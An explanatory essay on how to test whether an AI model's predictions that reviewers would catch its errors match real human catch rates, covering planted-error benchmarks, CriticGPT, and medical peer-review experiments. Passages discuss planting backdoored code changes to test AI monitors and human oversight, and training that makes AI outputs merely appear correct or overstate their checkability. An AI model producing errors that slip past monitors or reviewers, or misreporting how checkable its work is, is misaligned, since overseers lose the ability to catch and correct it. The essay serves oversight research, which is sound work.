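# Measuring whether a model's verifiability predictions match actual human checking

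## What a model claims when it says a reviewer would catch an error

A verifiability prediction is an AI model's stated probability that a specified kind of reviewer, working under specified conditions, would catch an error in the model's output if there were one. Many plans for using AI safely rely on human oversight to stop such errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that users are instructed in guidelines and interface messages to review and double-check outputs, but that the mechanisms they would need to do this are virtually absent. They argue that having a reviewer does not guarantee reliable review. If a model could predict which of its errors people would catch, its predictions would at least show where review is weak.

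Suppose an AI agent analyses a year of a retailer's sales records and writes a four-page memo with a recommendation. The agent adds that if the analysis contains a mistake, a reviewer with 20 minutes would catch it with probability 0.8. This figure applies only to cases where the memo is wrong, so the manager who receives it can't infer that the memo is probably right. An agent that errs in one memo out of a hundred and an agent that errs in half of them could both accurately give the same figure.

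### Three probabilities that sound alike

A verifiability prediction estimates the chance that a reviewer will catch an error in a memo if there is one. The chance that the memo is wrong and the reviewer's confidence after reading it are separate quantities.

In financial auditing, *AS 1101*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit risk, distinguishes the risk that accounts contain a material misstatement from "detection risk", the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists. Detection risk is one minus the probability that the procedures catch an existing misstatement. Under the standard, it depends on how effective the procedures are and how carefully the auditor applies them, and the auditor must reduce it where the risk of misstatement is higher.

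The two chances multiply:

$$P(\text{wrong and uncaught}) = P(\text{error}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{catch} \mid \text{error})\bigr)$$

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on whether AI saves time, uses the same product for the defects that escape a check. If the agent writes 1,000 memos and gets 10% of them wrong, reviewers face 100 bad memos. With a catch probability of 0.8 they stop 80, and 20 go through, which is 2% of all the memos. With a catch probability of 0.5, 50 go through, or 5%. Now let the retailer switch to a more accurate agent that errs in only 6% of memos but makes subtler mistakes, which reviewers catch half the time. That agent leaves 3% of memos wrong and uncaught, so the more accurate agent does more harm than the one that erred in 10% of memos and was easier to check. (Lijo's version of the formula assumes at most one defect that matters in each draft.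 A memo with several needs the calculation error by error.)

Some evidence suggests that a model can become more accurate without its errors becoming easier to detect. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define "error verifiability" as how well a model's written justification lets a rater judge whether the answer is correct. They followed two families of open models through successive stages of training. In one family, Tulu 3.1, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose by as much as 0.56, while the verifiability score changed little and showed no steady trend. They also examined wrong answers that raters had misjudged when shown the answer alone. When shown the reasoning too, raters judged 71.7% of these correctly at an intermediate stage of training, and 60.2% after a further stage that trained the model on preferences between outputs. The raters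 in these comparisons were language models. Zhu and colleagues had found moderate agreement between such raters and 19 undergraduates on 40 problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

A model that states 95% confidence in an answer is giving it a 5% chance of being wrong. That figure doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the error. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, in the version that outside developers can build into their apps. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and barely varied. They tested whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model's AUROC was 0.47, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.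 About 68% of its factual answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80 or more.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether wrong answers could be detected from features visible to a user. They took 3,019 high-confidence short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured fifteen such features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, which is too close to chance to be of practical use.

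The audit does not support reading this as a catch probability close to zero. It used no human subjects, and a reader who knows the subject or looks the answer up catches a wrong date without any clue in the wording. Pandey and colleagues present the missing clue as a necessary condition for users failing to protect themselves, and leave measuring actual harm to a user study. Their remedy shows how much a reviewer's tools matter. When they drew five fresh answers to the same question and compared them, agreement among the answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions.

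Of the three quantities, the reviewer's confidence is the least reliable stand-in for the others. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of people solving problems with AI, reports that on one problem 80.0% of participants were confident they could prove the solution correct, while actual correctness was 47.8%. The comparison is loose, because getting a problem right is a different task from finding a fault in a finished solution. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tests something closer. In that study, 50 people saw worked solutions in six formats, some with an error inserted. The format that splits a problem into ordered subproblems received the most votes as the best for locating errors (13 of 50), but it also drew the most false alarms. People reported errors in 20.8% of the correct solutions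 in that format, against 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. The votes had some basis, since people located 90.5% of the real errors in that format, but they located 95.5% with plain reasoning.

### What has to be fixed before there is anything to measure

The quantity behind the agent's sentence can be written as

$$p_i(R, C) = P(\text{catch} \mid \text{error } i,\ \text{reviewer group } R,\ \text{review conditions } C)$$

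and this is the catch probability: the chance that a reviewer drawn from group R, working under conditions C, catches the particular error i. Nobody observes it directly. If 40 analysts review the memo and 30 of them find the error, the catch rate is 0.75, and that rate is an estimate of the catch probability. Each symbol stands for something that the agent's sentence left open.

A prediction that "a reviewer" would catch an error is neither true nor false until someone specifies the group of reviewers. The reviewer could be the manager, a junior analyst, or the person who built the sales database. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models workers who hand tasks to AI, and gives each worker a verification reliability, so that two people who put in the same effort can detect errors at different rates.

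The sentence did at least specify the time, and Lijo's model shows how much that matters. In the model, the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the mean time it takes to find it. A catch probability of 0.8 at 20 minutes implies a κ of about 12.4 minutes. On the same curve, the probability is 0.33 at 5 minutes, 0.55 at 10 and 0.96 at 40. The curve comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects and nobody has fitted it to readers of memos, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the catch probability changes with reviewing time.

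Whether a reviewer would catch an error also depends on the tools and materials they have. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study that observed 22 professional analysts as they checked AI-made data analyses. They began with the procedure, asking what the tool had done, and turned to the data when something looked off, to see whether the result made sense. A reviewer who receives only the four-page memo cannot begin with the procedure. If the agent lost 3% of the sales records when it merged two files, the code or the row counts might reveal it, but the memo probably would not. A reviewer who has the code may still miss the error, because people may struggle to carry out a check even when its result would be informative, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The memo will also contain some claims that are easy to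 check and others that are hard. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, makes this distinction within programming, where it is easy to verify that code passes a specific test and hard to verify that it fulfils its specification.

The conditions of a check include the reviewer's instructions and pay, the share of outputs that contain errors, and the explanation that comes with an answer. More explanation does not always help. The undergraduates Zhu and colleagues tested judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning.

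The word "catch" needs the most careful definition, because it can mean that the reviewer rejects the memo, points to the error, or repairs it. Zhu and colleagues asked raters for a verdict, correct or incorrect. Lim and colleagues asked participants to pick the step that contained the error, with "No error" and "I cannot determine" among the options. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports the verdict and the location as separate outcomes. If any rejection counts as a catch, a reviewer who rejects every memo has a catch rate of 100%, so the false-alarm rate has to be reported too. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a rater who accepts every answer catches no errors but, as Zhu and colleagues note, will be right 90% of the time if the model is.

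Repair is a further step at which things go wrong. In the model of Huang and colleagues a worker who detects an error redoes the task, and succeeds with some probability of their own. Take an agent that is right 90% of the time, a catch probability of 0.8, and a worker who succeeds 75% of the time, which is the value that Huang and colleagues use in their illustration. The finished work is right in

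$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.96$$

of cases. Of the 4% that stay wrong, half slipped past the reviewer and half are errors that the reviewer caught and then replaced with a new mistake. An organisation that hears "0.8" and expects 2% of its memos to be wrong will find twice as many.

A reviewer may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve experts an AI system's scores for teaching videos after replacing some of the scores with wrong ones. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score and could then revise their own. Their agreement ratings separated the altered scores from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.77. Dong and colleagues separately measured whether the experts' revisions moved toward the false score. An expert who marks "disagree" and changes nothing has caught the error only if the rule doesn't require a revision.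 For the memo, a workable rule might be that the reviewer identifies the wrong figure, or the step that produced it, in writing within the 20 minutes.

### Asking with the error in view, and without it

A tester can ask the model this question in two ways. In the informed form, the tester shows the model a specific error, such as a table's third row double-counting returns, and asks whether an analyst with 20 minutes would find it. In the uninformed form, the model has not identified an error and estimates the chance that a reviewer would catch one if it existed. The agent's claim about its own memo was uninformed, as are nearly all such claims in actual use, because an agent that had identified a mistake could correct it.

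The informed question is much easier to test, because there is one definite error that reviewers either find or miss, and the tester can compare the model's estimate with the catch rate. The question is hard for the model because it already knows the error, and an error like the double-counted returns seems obvious once someone has pointed it out. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), a study of predicted exam difficulty, calls a related problem the curse of knowledge. It found that more than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions in the third that people found hardest. The study used exam questions rather than planted errors, but the same worry applies.

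An uninformed prediction is an average. If $w_i$ is the chance that the error is error i, given that the memo contains one, then the correct prediction is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(R, C)$$

and the model can go wrong in either factor. It may misjudge how easily people spot a given error, or it may misjudge which errors it tends to make. The invented figures below show the second failure on its own, with every individual catch probability exactly right.

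| Error in the memo | Catch probability | Share of errors the model assumes | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped total | 0.95 | 70% | 50% |
| Records lost in merging files | 0.60 | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong year used for comparison | 0.20 | 10% | 20% |
| **Average catch probability** | | **0.81** | **0.70** |

The agent reports a 0.8 probability that a reviewer would catch an error in a memo, but the true probability is 0.7. If 10% of memos have errors, about 3% of all memos contain an error that the reviewer misses, rather than the 2% the manager expected.

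There is reason to expect a model to overestimate how often reviewers would catch its errors. An agent that rereads its draft removes the errors it can see, and those left are likely to be harder for people to see too. Training may make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to appear correct to human judges, which would leave errors that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch. This is an argument about training incentives, not a measured effect on catch rates, but it suggests that a model should not assume its errors are a random sample of all possible errors.

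The uninformed question can also be misread. A model that rates the memo as sound may well give a low number when asked whether a reviewer would find a mistake in it. If the memo has a 10% chance of containing an error and a reviewer would catch that error with probability 0.8, the right answer to that question is 0.08. The prompt therefore has to tell the model to assume that there is an error.

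The uninformed answer is hard to test because most outputs contain no error to catch. If 10% of memos are wrong, only about 20 of 200 contain one. Someone has to identify those 20 by a stronger method than the review under study, and that method will miss some errors too. Any error missed by both the reviewers and the later audit is never counted. Such errors are probably the hard ones, so the measured catch rate comes out too high. The alternative is to plant errors in the outputs. The tester then knows where the planted errors are and how many there were to catch, but also chooses the mix of errors, which may differ from the mix the model was averaging over. The tester must also decide which version of the memo the model sees. If the model reads the altered memo and spots the error, it is answering the informed question, even if the tester meant to ask the uninformed one.

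### The order of a test

A sound test has four steps, and their order matters: freeze the output, record the prediction, run the review, score the result.

Freezing means that the memo, including any planted error, does not change afterward. If the agent can still revise it after giving a number, the reviewers may check a different version from the one the number applies to.

Along with the probability, the record should state the reviewer group, the time allowed, the materials, what counts as a catch, and whether the model had seen the error. Otherwise a tester can defend almost any failed prediction afterwards by deciding that the reviewers were the wrong sort of people or that a vague complaint about the table counted as a catch. The tester should also hide the prediction from the reviewers, because it can change how carefully they check. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer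 checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The reviewer was a language model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the size of the effect does not transfer to people, but the danger does. A reviewer who reads that errors in a memo are easy to catch may slow down and look for them, or may relax, and either response changes the outcome the model was predicting.

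In some deployments reviewers will see the model's prediction, since much of its purpose is to help people decide where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, describes reviewers who sort their work by a tool's stated confidence and inspect the lowest-confidence outputs first. In such deployments, seeing the prediction is one of the review conditions, so the tester needs a separate group of reviewers who see it.

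Reviewers should work under the recorded conditions, and some of the memos they receive should have no known error. If every memo is flawed, reviewers learn that there is always something to find, and the tester cannot count false alarms. A separate judge who has not seen the prediction then applies the written rule and marks each review of a flawed memo as a catch or a miss.

Scoring, the last step, needs many reviews. A single analyst who misses the error does not refute a prediction of 0.8, which allows for one miss in five. Across many errors, the tester can check calibration (whether errors given 80% are caught about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether errors with higher predictions are caught more often). A model that answered 0.8 for every error could be well calibrated on average but would not help a manager decide which memo to read twice. The usual summary, the Brier score,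 averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, with a catch as 1 and a miss as 0. Few direct tests go through all four steps with human reviewers, and much of the available evidence covers only how often people catch errors that someone else has planted.

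## Planting errors whose location is known

To plant an error, a tester takes an output that appears to be correct, makes one part of it wrong, and records what changed and where. Much of the recent work on planting errors comes from benchmarks that test AI systems on reviewing scientific papers. The benchmarks' methods for making and checking errors apply just as well to tests with human reviewers, though the AI systems' scores can't be used to predict what people catch.

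### Choosing the outputs and the errors

The output should contain no errors before the tester plants one. Otherwise the test records a miss when a reviewer finds a real mistake but overlooks the planted one. For this reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from papers that had passed peer review at a large machine-learning conference. It also uses papers recent enough that the AI reviewers had probably not seen the originals in training. A human reviewer could gain a similar advantage by looking up the original and comparing the two versions. To check that the retailer's memo is correct, the tester could recompute the analysis from the raw sales records before planting an error.

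Next, the tester chooses which kinds of error to plant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used four: small edits to mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and errors in experimental design or analysis. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak drew up 62 categories for experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in ten papers. The first attempt failed because the errors were so basic that AI models found them easily. Litvak made harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

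Of the 100 errors, seven were missed by every AI system Litvak tested, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of pre-registration (a plan filed before the data come in) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and kept the ones that worked. Catching an omission is also harder to define, because the reviewer has no wrong sentence to point to. If the memo doesn't mention that it leaves out online sales, and a reviewer asks in the margin whether they are included, the tester needs a rule, written beforehand, for whether that question counts as a catch.

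The severity of planted errors also needs a definition. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first had a language model rewrite paragraphs in papers, around randomly chosen sentences, so that each paragraph contradicted the rest of the paper it came from. Some rewrites contradicted a claim in the abstract, and others a minor detail of implementation. To separate them, they had a model map each paper as a graph of claims, evidence and methods, and counted the links between the altered passage and a main claim. They treated errors further from the main claims as less severe, and AI reviewers caught fewer of them.

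In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) graded errors as subtle, clear or blatant within each of four types. A subtle numerical error is a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one is a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. They caution that grades can be compared only within a type, so a "clear" citation error may be much harder to find than a "clear" numerical one.

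How important an error is and how easy it is to find are different properties, and anyone testing verifiability predictions should record both. The predictions are about how easy errors are to find, so if reviewers catch nearly every planted error, the test can't show whether a model distinguishes easy errors from hard ones, however serious the errors are.

### Writing errors that hold together

Many planted errors are contradictions, which a reviewer can find by comparing two passages. Suppose the tester changes "returns fell by 4%" to "returns rose by 4%" in the memo's summary and leaves the table alone. A careful reader will notice without knowing anything about the sales data. But suppose the agent lost 3% of the records when it merged two files. All the tables and sentences written after the merge would be consistent with each other but slightly wrong. To plant that error faithfully,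 the tester has to break the merge in the code, rerun the analysis and have the agent write the memo from the bad figures.

Teo and colleagues chose to plant contradictions because a contradiction gives an unambiguous target. *SciReview*, a benchmark of conceptual errors, excludes errors that break the text's internal coherence, along with trivial lookup mistakes and unsupported falsehoods. A domain expert alters an expert-written research text and records why each change is wrong. Catch rates from the first design would measure how well people notice that a document contradicts itself, while those from *SciReview* would measure how well they notice errors in an internally consistent document. Testing verifiability predictions about an agent's analysis usually requires the second measure.

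*SciReview* also sorts its errors into difficulty tiers by testing them on several leading AI models. This is a sensible way to build a hard test for AI, but it complicates a test of verifiability predictions because the errors that models miss are not necessarily the ones that people miss. If the model whose predictions are being tested was also used to filter the errors, the set will contain a disproportionate number that this model struggles to detect, and its predictions may look worse than they would on an ordinary mix.

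### Checking that each error is real

Some planted errors are not actually errors. The changed sentence may be defensible, or the change may make no difference. Suppose a tester plants 50 errors, 10 of which are invalid, and reviewers catch 28 of the 40 real ones. The true catch rate is 0.70, but a tester who counts all 50 will record 0.56. A model that had predicted 0.70 would then look overconfident because of the tester's mistakes.

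The benchmarks differ in how they guard against this. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted an edit only if it passed an automatic check, and otherwise tried again. Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial and superficial edits. Litvak spot-checked the errors and acknowledges not checking all 100 by hand. A stricter method would be to give an independent expert the original and altered passages, unlabelled, and ask which is wrong and why. If the expert can't tell, or picks the original, the planted error should be removed from the set.

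| Benchmark | Who wrote the errors | Errors per altered copy | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Language models | Usually four | Automatic check of each edit |
| Teo and colleagues | Language model | One | Human audit of wording in a sample of 50 |
| Litvak | Researcher working with Claude | Ten | Spot checks |
| Xi and colleagues | Language models | One | Filters for trivial edits |
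| *SciReview* | Domain experts | A small set | Written reasons and exclusion rules |

Reviewers may notice even a valid planted error because of its wording. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions from Teo and colleagues did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Some incoherence is unavoidable, since a contradiction conflicts with the text around it. But if a reviewer catches an error because the sentence is jarring, and would have missed the same error in smooth prose, the measured catch rate will be too high. Testers who ask raters to check for this should mix in unaltered passages, because ordinary scientific prose doesn't always flow either.

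The judge that decides whether a review caught the planted error also needs checking. Teo and colleagues used a language model as the judge. On papers with no planted contradiction, it correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time, but it recognised only 86.8% of the cases in which their own review system had found the contradiction. If a judge with that sensitivity scored human reviews, a true catch rate of 0.80 would appear as 0.69.

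### How many errors to put in a copy

Zubeldia and colleagues made twelve errors for each paper, one for every combination of the four types and three severities. They spread these over three copies, so that each copy had one error of each type, and kept a fourth copy clean. Spreading the errors out keeps each copy closer to a typical paper, which rarely has a dozen serious faults. They ended up with 15 clean and 45 altered copies in each of two fields. These contained 357 errors instead of 360, because one paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.

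Putting more errors in a copy yields more data per hour of reviewing, but it also changes how people review. Someone who has found three mistakes in a four-page memo may read the rest with unusual suspicion, or may decide that the job is done. Either reaction affects how likely they are to catch a fourth. Planting only one error per copy avoids this but takes much more reviewing time to collect the same amount of data.

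The test needs more reviewers if they are human. An AI reviewer can read all four copies of a memo afresh, but a person who has read one copy will notice what is different in the next, so each copy needs its own readers. If the tester wants 40 reviews of every copy, four copies take 160 people, although each of them can also review other memos.

Testers use the clean copies to measure false alarms, but "clean" only means that nobody has planted an error, so these copies may still contain real mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues had each objection that reviewers raised against a clean copy checked and classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. Counting every objection as a false alarm would penalise reviewers who find real mistakes that the tester missed.

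### What OpenAI learned from planting bugs in 2024

An earlier study did show people planted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) were training a model at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors then wrote an explanation of each bug as though they had just found it in a code review. These explanations later served as the reference for deciding whether a reviewer had caught the bug.

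The contractors also had to test each bug against an AI critic and confirm that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace, but larger classifiers did better.

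Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors, who did not know whether a person or a model had written a review, rated from 1 to 7 whether it pointed out the recorded bug. They agreed with one another more on this question than on whether a review was complete or contained trivial complaints, which suggests that planting an error and recording it makes it easier to judge whether a reviewer found it.

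McAleese and colleagues report how often this second person caught the bug only as a bar in a chart, well below the bars for CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT. They attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and faced some bugs that were hard to spot. They note that better reviewers surely exist. Still, these were experienced contractors with ample time and tools, and they missed many bugs that a model could find.

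The study also compared planted bugs with natural ones, which came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Human reviews of these answers more often covered all the serious problems, and the bugs were less severe on average. As McAleese and colleagues point out, however, a natural bug could enter the set only if someone had already caught it. The comparison therefore leaves out the natural errors that everyone missed, which matter most for oversight, and it can't show that natural errors are easier to catch than planted ones.

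In another experiment in the study, CriticGPT examined a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers that were flawed. Still, the result shows that one reviewer's approval is not enough to treat an output as a clean copy.

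OpenAI announced in its summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT to help label its training data. The planting procedure has outlasted CriticGPT. When OpenAI later introduced a code reviewer with access to whole repositories, it described CriticGPT as a tool for simpler tasks that had not been suitable for deployment.

### The objection that planted errors are not natural errors

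A planted error is useful only if people's responses to it reveal something about real errors. Litvak identifies two ways this can fail. Individual planted errors may be unlike real ones, and the mix of error types may be wrong even if each error is realistic.

The OpenAI study has evidence of both. The planted bugs differed in difficulty and severity from the natural ones in the comparison set, and CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, while the study dealt with errors that a reviewer can point to in one place.

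No single correction factor can fix this bias, because planted errors can be either harder or easier to find than natural ones. Contractors who try to fool an AI critic may write bugs that are harder to find than usual, while a language model that inserts a contradiction into a smooth paragraph may produce errors that are easier to find. The tester has to find out which way a given set is biased, and can use several methods to make planted errors more like natural ones.

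One way to get errors whose location is known is to have experts annotate flawed work that already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning. These errors are natural if nobody wrote the solutions to be wrong on purpose. But experts can only mark the errors they find, so the annotations may miss the hardest ones.

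Finding natural errors in published work is also slow. Xi and colleagues report that the notes accompanying withdrawn papers often don't identify the exact error, and that critics on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, sometimes misread the paper. One earlier team that drew on such common sources collected 91 annotated errors from 83 papers.

Software offers a partial way round this. McAleese and colleagues collected natural programming errors by running ChatGPT's solutions to difficult competition problems against a test suite. They showed contractors a passing and a failing solution to the same problem and asked which one passed. The contractors had up to 20 minutes and could not run the code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder. Because the test suite rather than a person had identified the bad solutions, this set did not favour errors that people find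 easily. However, a failed test shows only that an error exists, so a study that asks reviewers to point to the error would still need someone to locate it.

Another way is to restore mistakes that someone later corrected. Greptile (2025), a company that sells an AI code reviewer, traced 50 bug fixes in five open-source projects back to the changes that had introduced the bugs, then submitted those changes for review again. The errors occurred naturally, and the later fix shows where each one is. Because they had made it into the project, they also differ from bugs that a reviewer spots at first sight. Greptile excluded very large changes and changes to a single file, and it was comparing commercial tools, so its results don't show how often people catch such bugs. The method also leaves out mistakes that no one has found.

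A third approach is to plant errors that match those the model is known to make. In the earlier memo example, reviewers catch the three errors with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20, which average 0.70 over the agent's true mix of errors. If the tester plants equal numbers of each, reviewers will catch only 58% of them on average, and a correct prediction of 0.70 will look too high. McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to insert subtle errors that resemble its ordinary mistakes, but they left this for future work.

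These approaches work best together. A tester can plant a large set of errors, add a smaller set of annotated or restored ones, and have similar reviewers check both under the same conditions. If reviewers catch each type of error at similar rates in both sets, the tester can put some trust in the planted set. Matching the mix of planted errors to the model's own still requires an estimate of how often the model makes each type, including errors nobody found.

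### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can provide that estimate. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a batch of memos. Reviewers catch 12 of them, and they also find 9 natural errors. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so if they are equally good at finding natural ones, the 9 they found are 60% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{9}{12/20} = 15$$

The seeding estimator gives an estimate of 15 natural errors in all, including 6 that reviewers missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate a fish population when they tag some fish, release them, and count how many in the next catch have tags.

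Chance alone makes the answer rough. With only 20 planted errors, a 95% confidence interval for the catch probability runs from 0.36 to 0.81, which would put the number of natural errors anywhere from 11 to 25. Planting more errors narrows that range, but it does nothing about the assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find. If that assumption is wrong, the same 9 natural errors can mean very different things:

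| Share of natural errors that reviewers catch | Natural errors in all | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 60%, as with the planted errors | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |

Reviewers would report the same 9 errors in each case, so nothing in the reviews distinguishes the rows.

Applying the estimator separately to each type of error makes the assumption easier to meet. Litvak proposes a similar correction, which assumes that if reviewers catch only 10% of some type, there are ten times as many as they found. In the memo example, suppose a large review finds 95 mistyped totals, 36 lost-record errors and 8 wrong years. Using these raw counts as the mix of errors would give an average catch rate of about 82%, which is too high because reviewers find more of the easy errors. Dividing each count by the catch rate for its type gives 100, 60 and 40, which recovers the true mix and an average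 catch rate of 70%. As Litvak notes, the method fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because it would require dividing by zero. It also can't correct for natural errors being harder to catch than planted ones of the same type.

The effect on a verifiability prediction depends on which question the tester asked. An uninformed prediction is about the errors the model actually makes. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones. On the planted set, a prediction of 0.6 will look perfectly calibrated, and the correct prediction of 0.3 will look badly underconfident. If a developer then trains the model to improve its score, the training will push it toward overstating how checkable its work is.

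An informed prediction is more robust because it concerns one particular planted error, so the test is fair even if that error is unusual. The result becomes doubtful only when the tester generalises from it. A model might predict accurately how often people notice mistyped totals but predict poorly how often they notice lost records. If most of the planted errors were typing mistakes, the model would then get a better calibration score than it would on its own errors.

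### Planting flaws in live oversight

The tests so far take place outside normal work. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose planting flaws among the real activity of AI agents inside the companies that build them. The test would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past the automated monitors and then the human reviewers. They also suggest planting flawed proposals for major decisions and counting how often people override them.

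Pistillo and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory doesn't. Both keep the test inside ordinary work, which helps keep reviewers from expecting an error in every document. Even so, they warn that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Unlike a fictitious weapon, a backdoor planted in live code might do harm if the reviewer misses it, so the tester needs a separate safeguard that stops the change from taking effect.

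The proposed measure combines the chance that a planted flaw reaches a human reviewer with the chance that the reviewer catches it. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. A planted flaw could therefore escape because no person saw it, even if reviewers catch every flaw they see. The combined figure is the right one for a regulator who wants to know whether flaws get through. But someone testing a prediction about human reviewers has to count only the flaws that a person reviewed, or place flaws directly in the reviewers' queue. Apollo Research has already run planted-flaw tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, though Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of human reviewers.

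## How many planted errors human reviewers catch

Medical journals have run some of the largest tests of how many planted errors human reviewers catch. In three of these tests, reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. In recent studies of people checking the work of AI agents, the share caught was usually between two-fifths and a little over half, although these studies define a catch differently.

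### Altered manuscripts at medical journals

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding who wrote the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

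But the conditions may have changed the reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers who didn't know who the authors were had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), although they found about as many weaknesses as the others. A tester who counted every recommendation to reject as a catch might have concluded that hiding the authors' names made reviewers worse at finding errors.

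One group in the trial did not know it was taking part in a study, and Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between groups. This slightly eases the worry that people check more carefully when they suspect a test. But peer reviewers expect to look for faults anyway, so the result may not apply to someone who reads an AI agent's memo between meetings.

Also in 1998, Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a fictitious manuscript containing major and minor errors. The journal sent it to 203 reviewers, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). The reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Few errors in a paper are more serious, and a reader can find this one by comparing the results with the conclusions. A model that predicted catch rates in proportion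 to an error's importance would have badly overestimated this one.

The largest of the three tests took place at the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor methodological errors. The papers were previously published reports of randomised trials, and the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. This made it harder for reviewers to look up the originals.

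Reviewers had three weeks, were unpaid and knew they were in a study, according to an earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Two blinded raters counted the errors that each review mentioned. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. They reported about one of the five minor errors.

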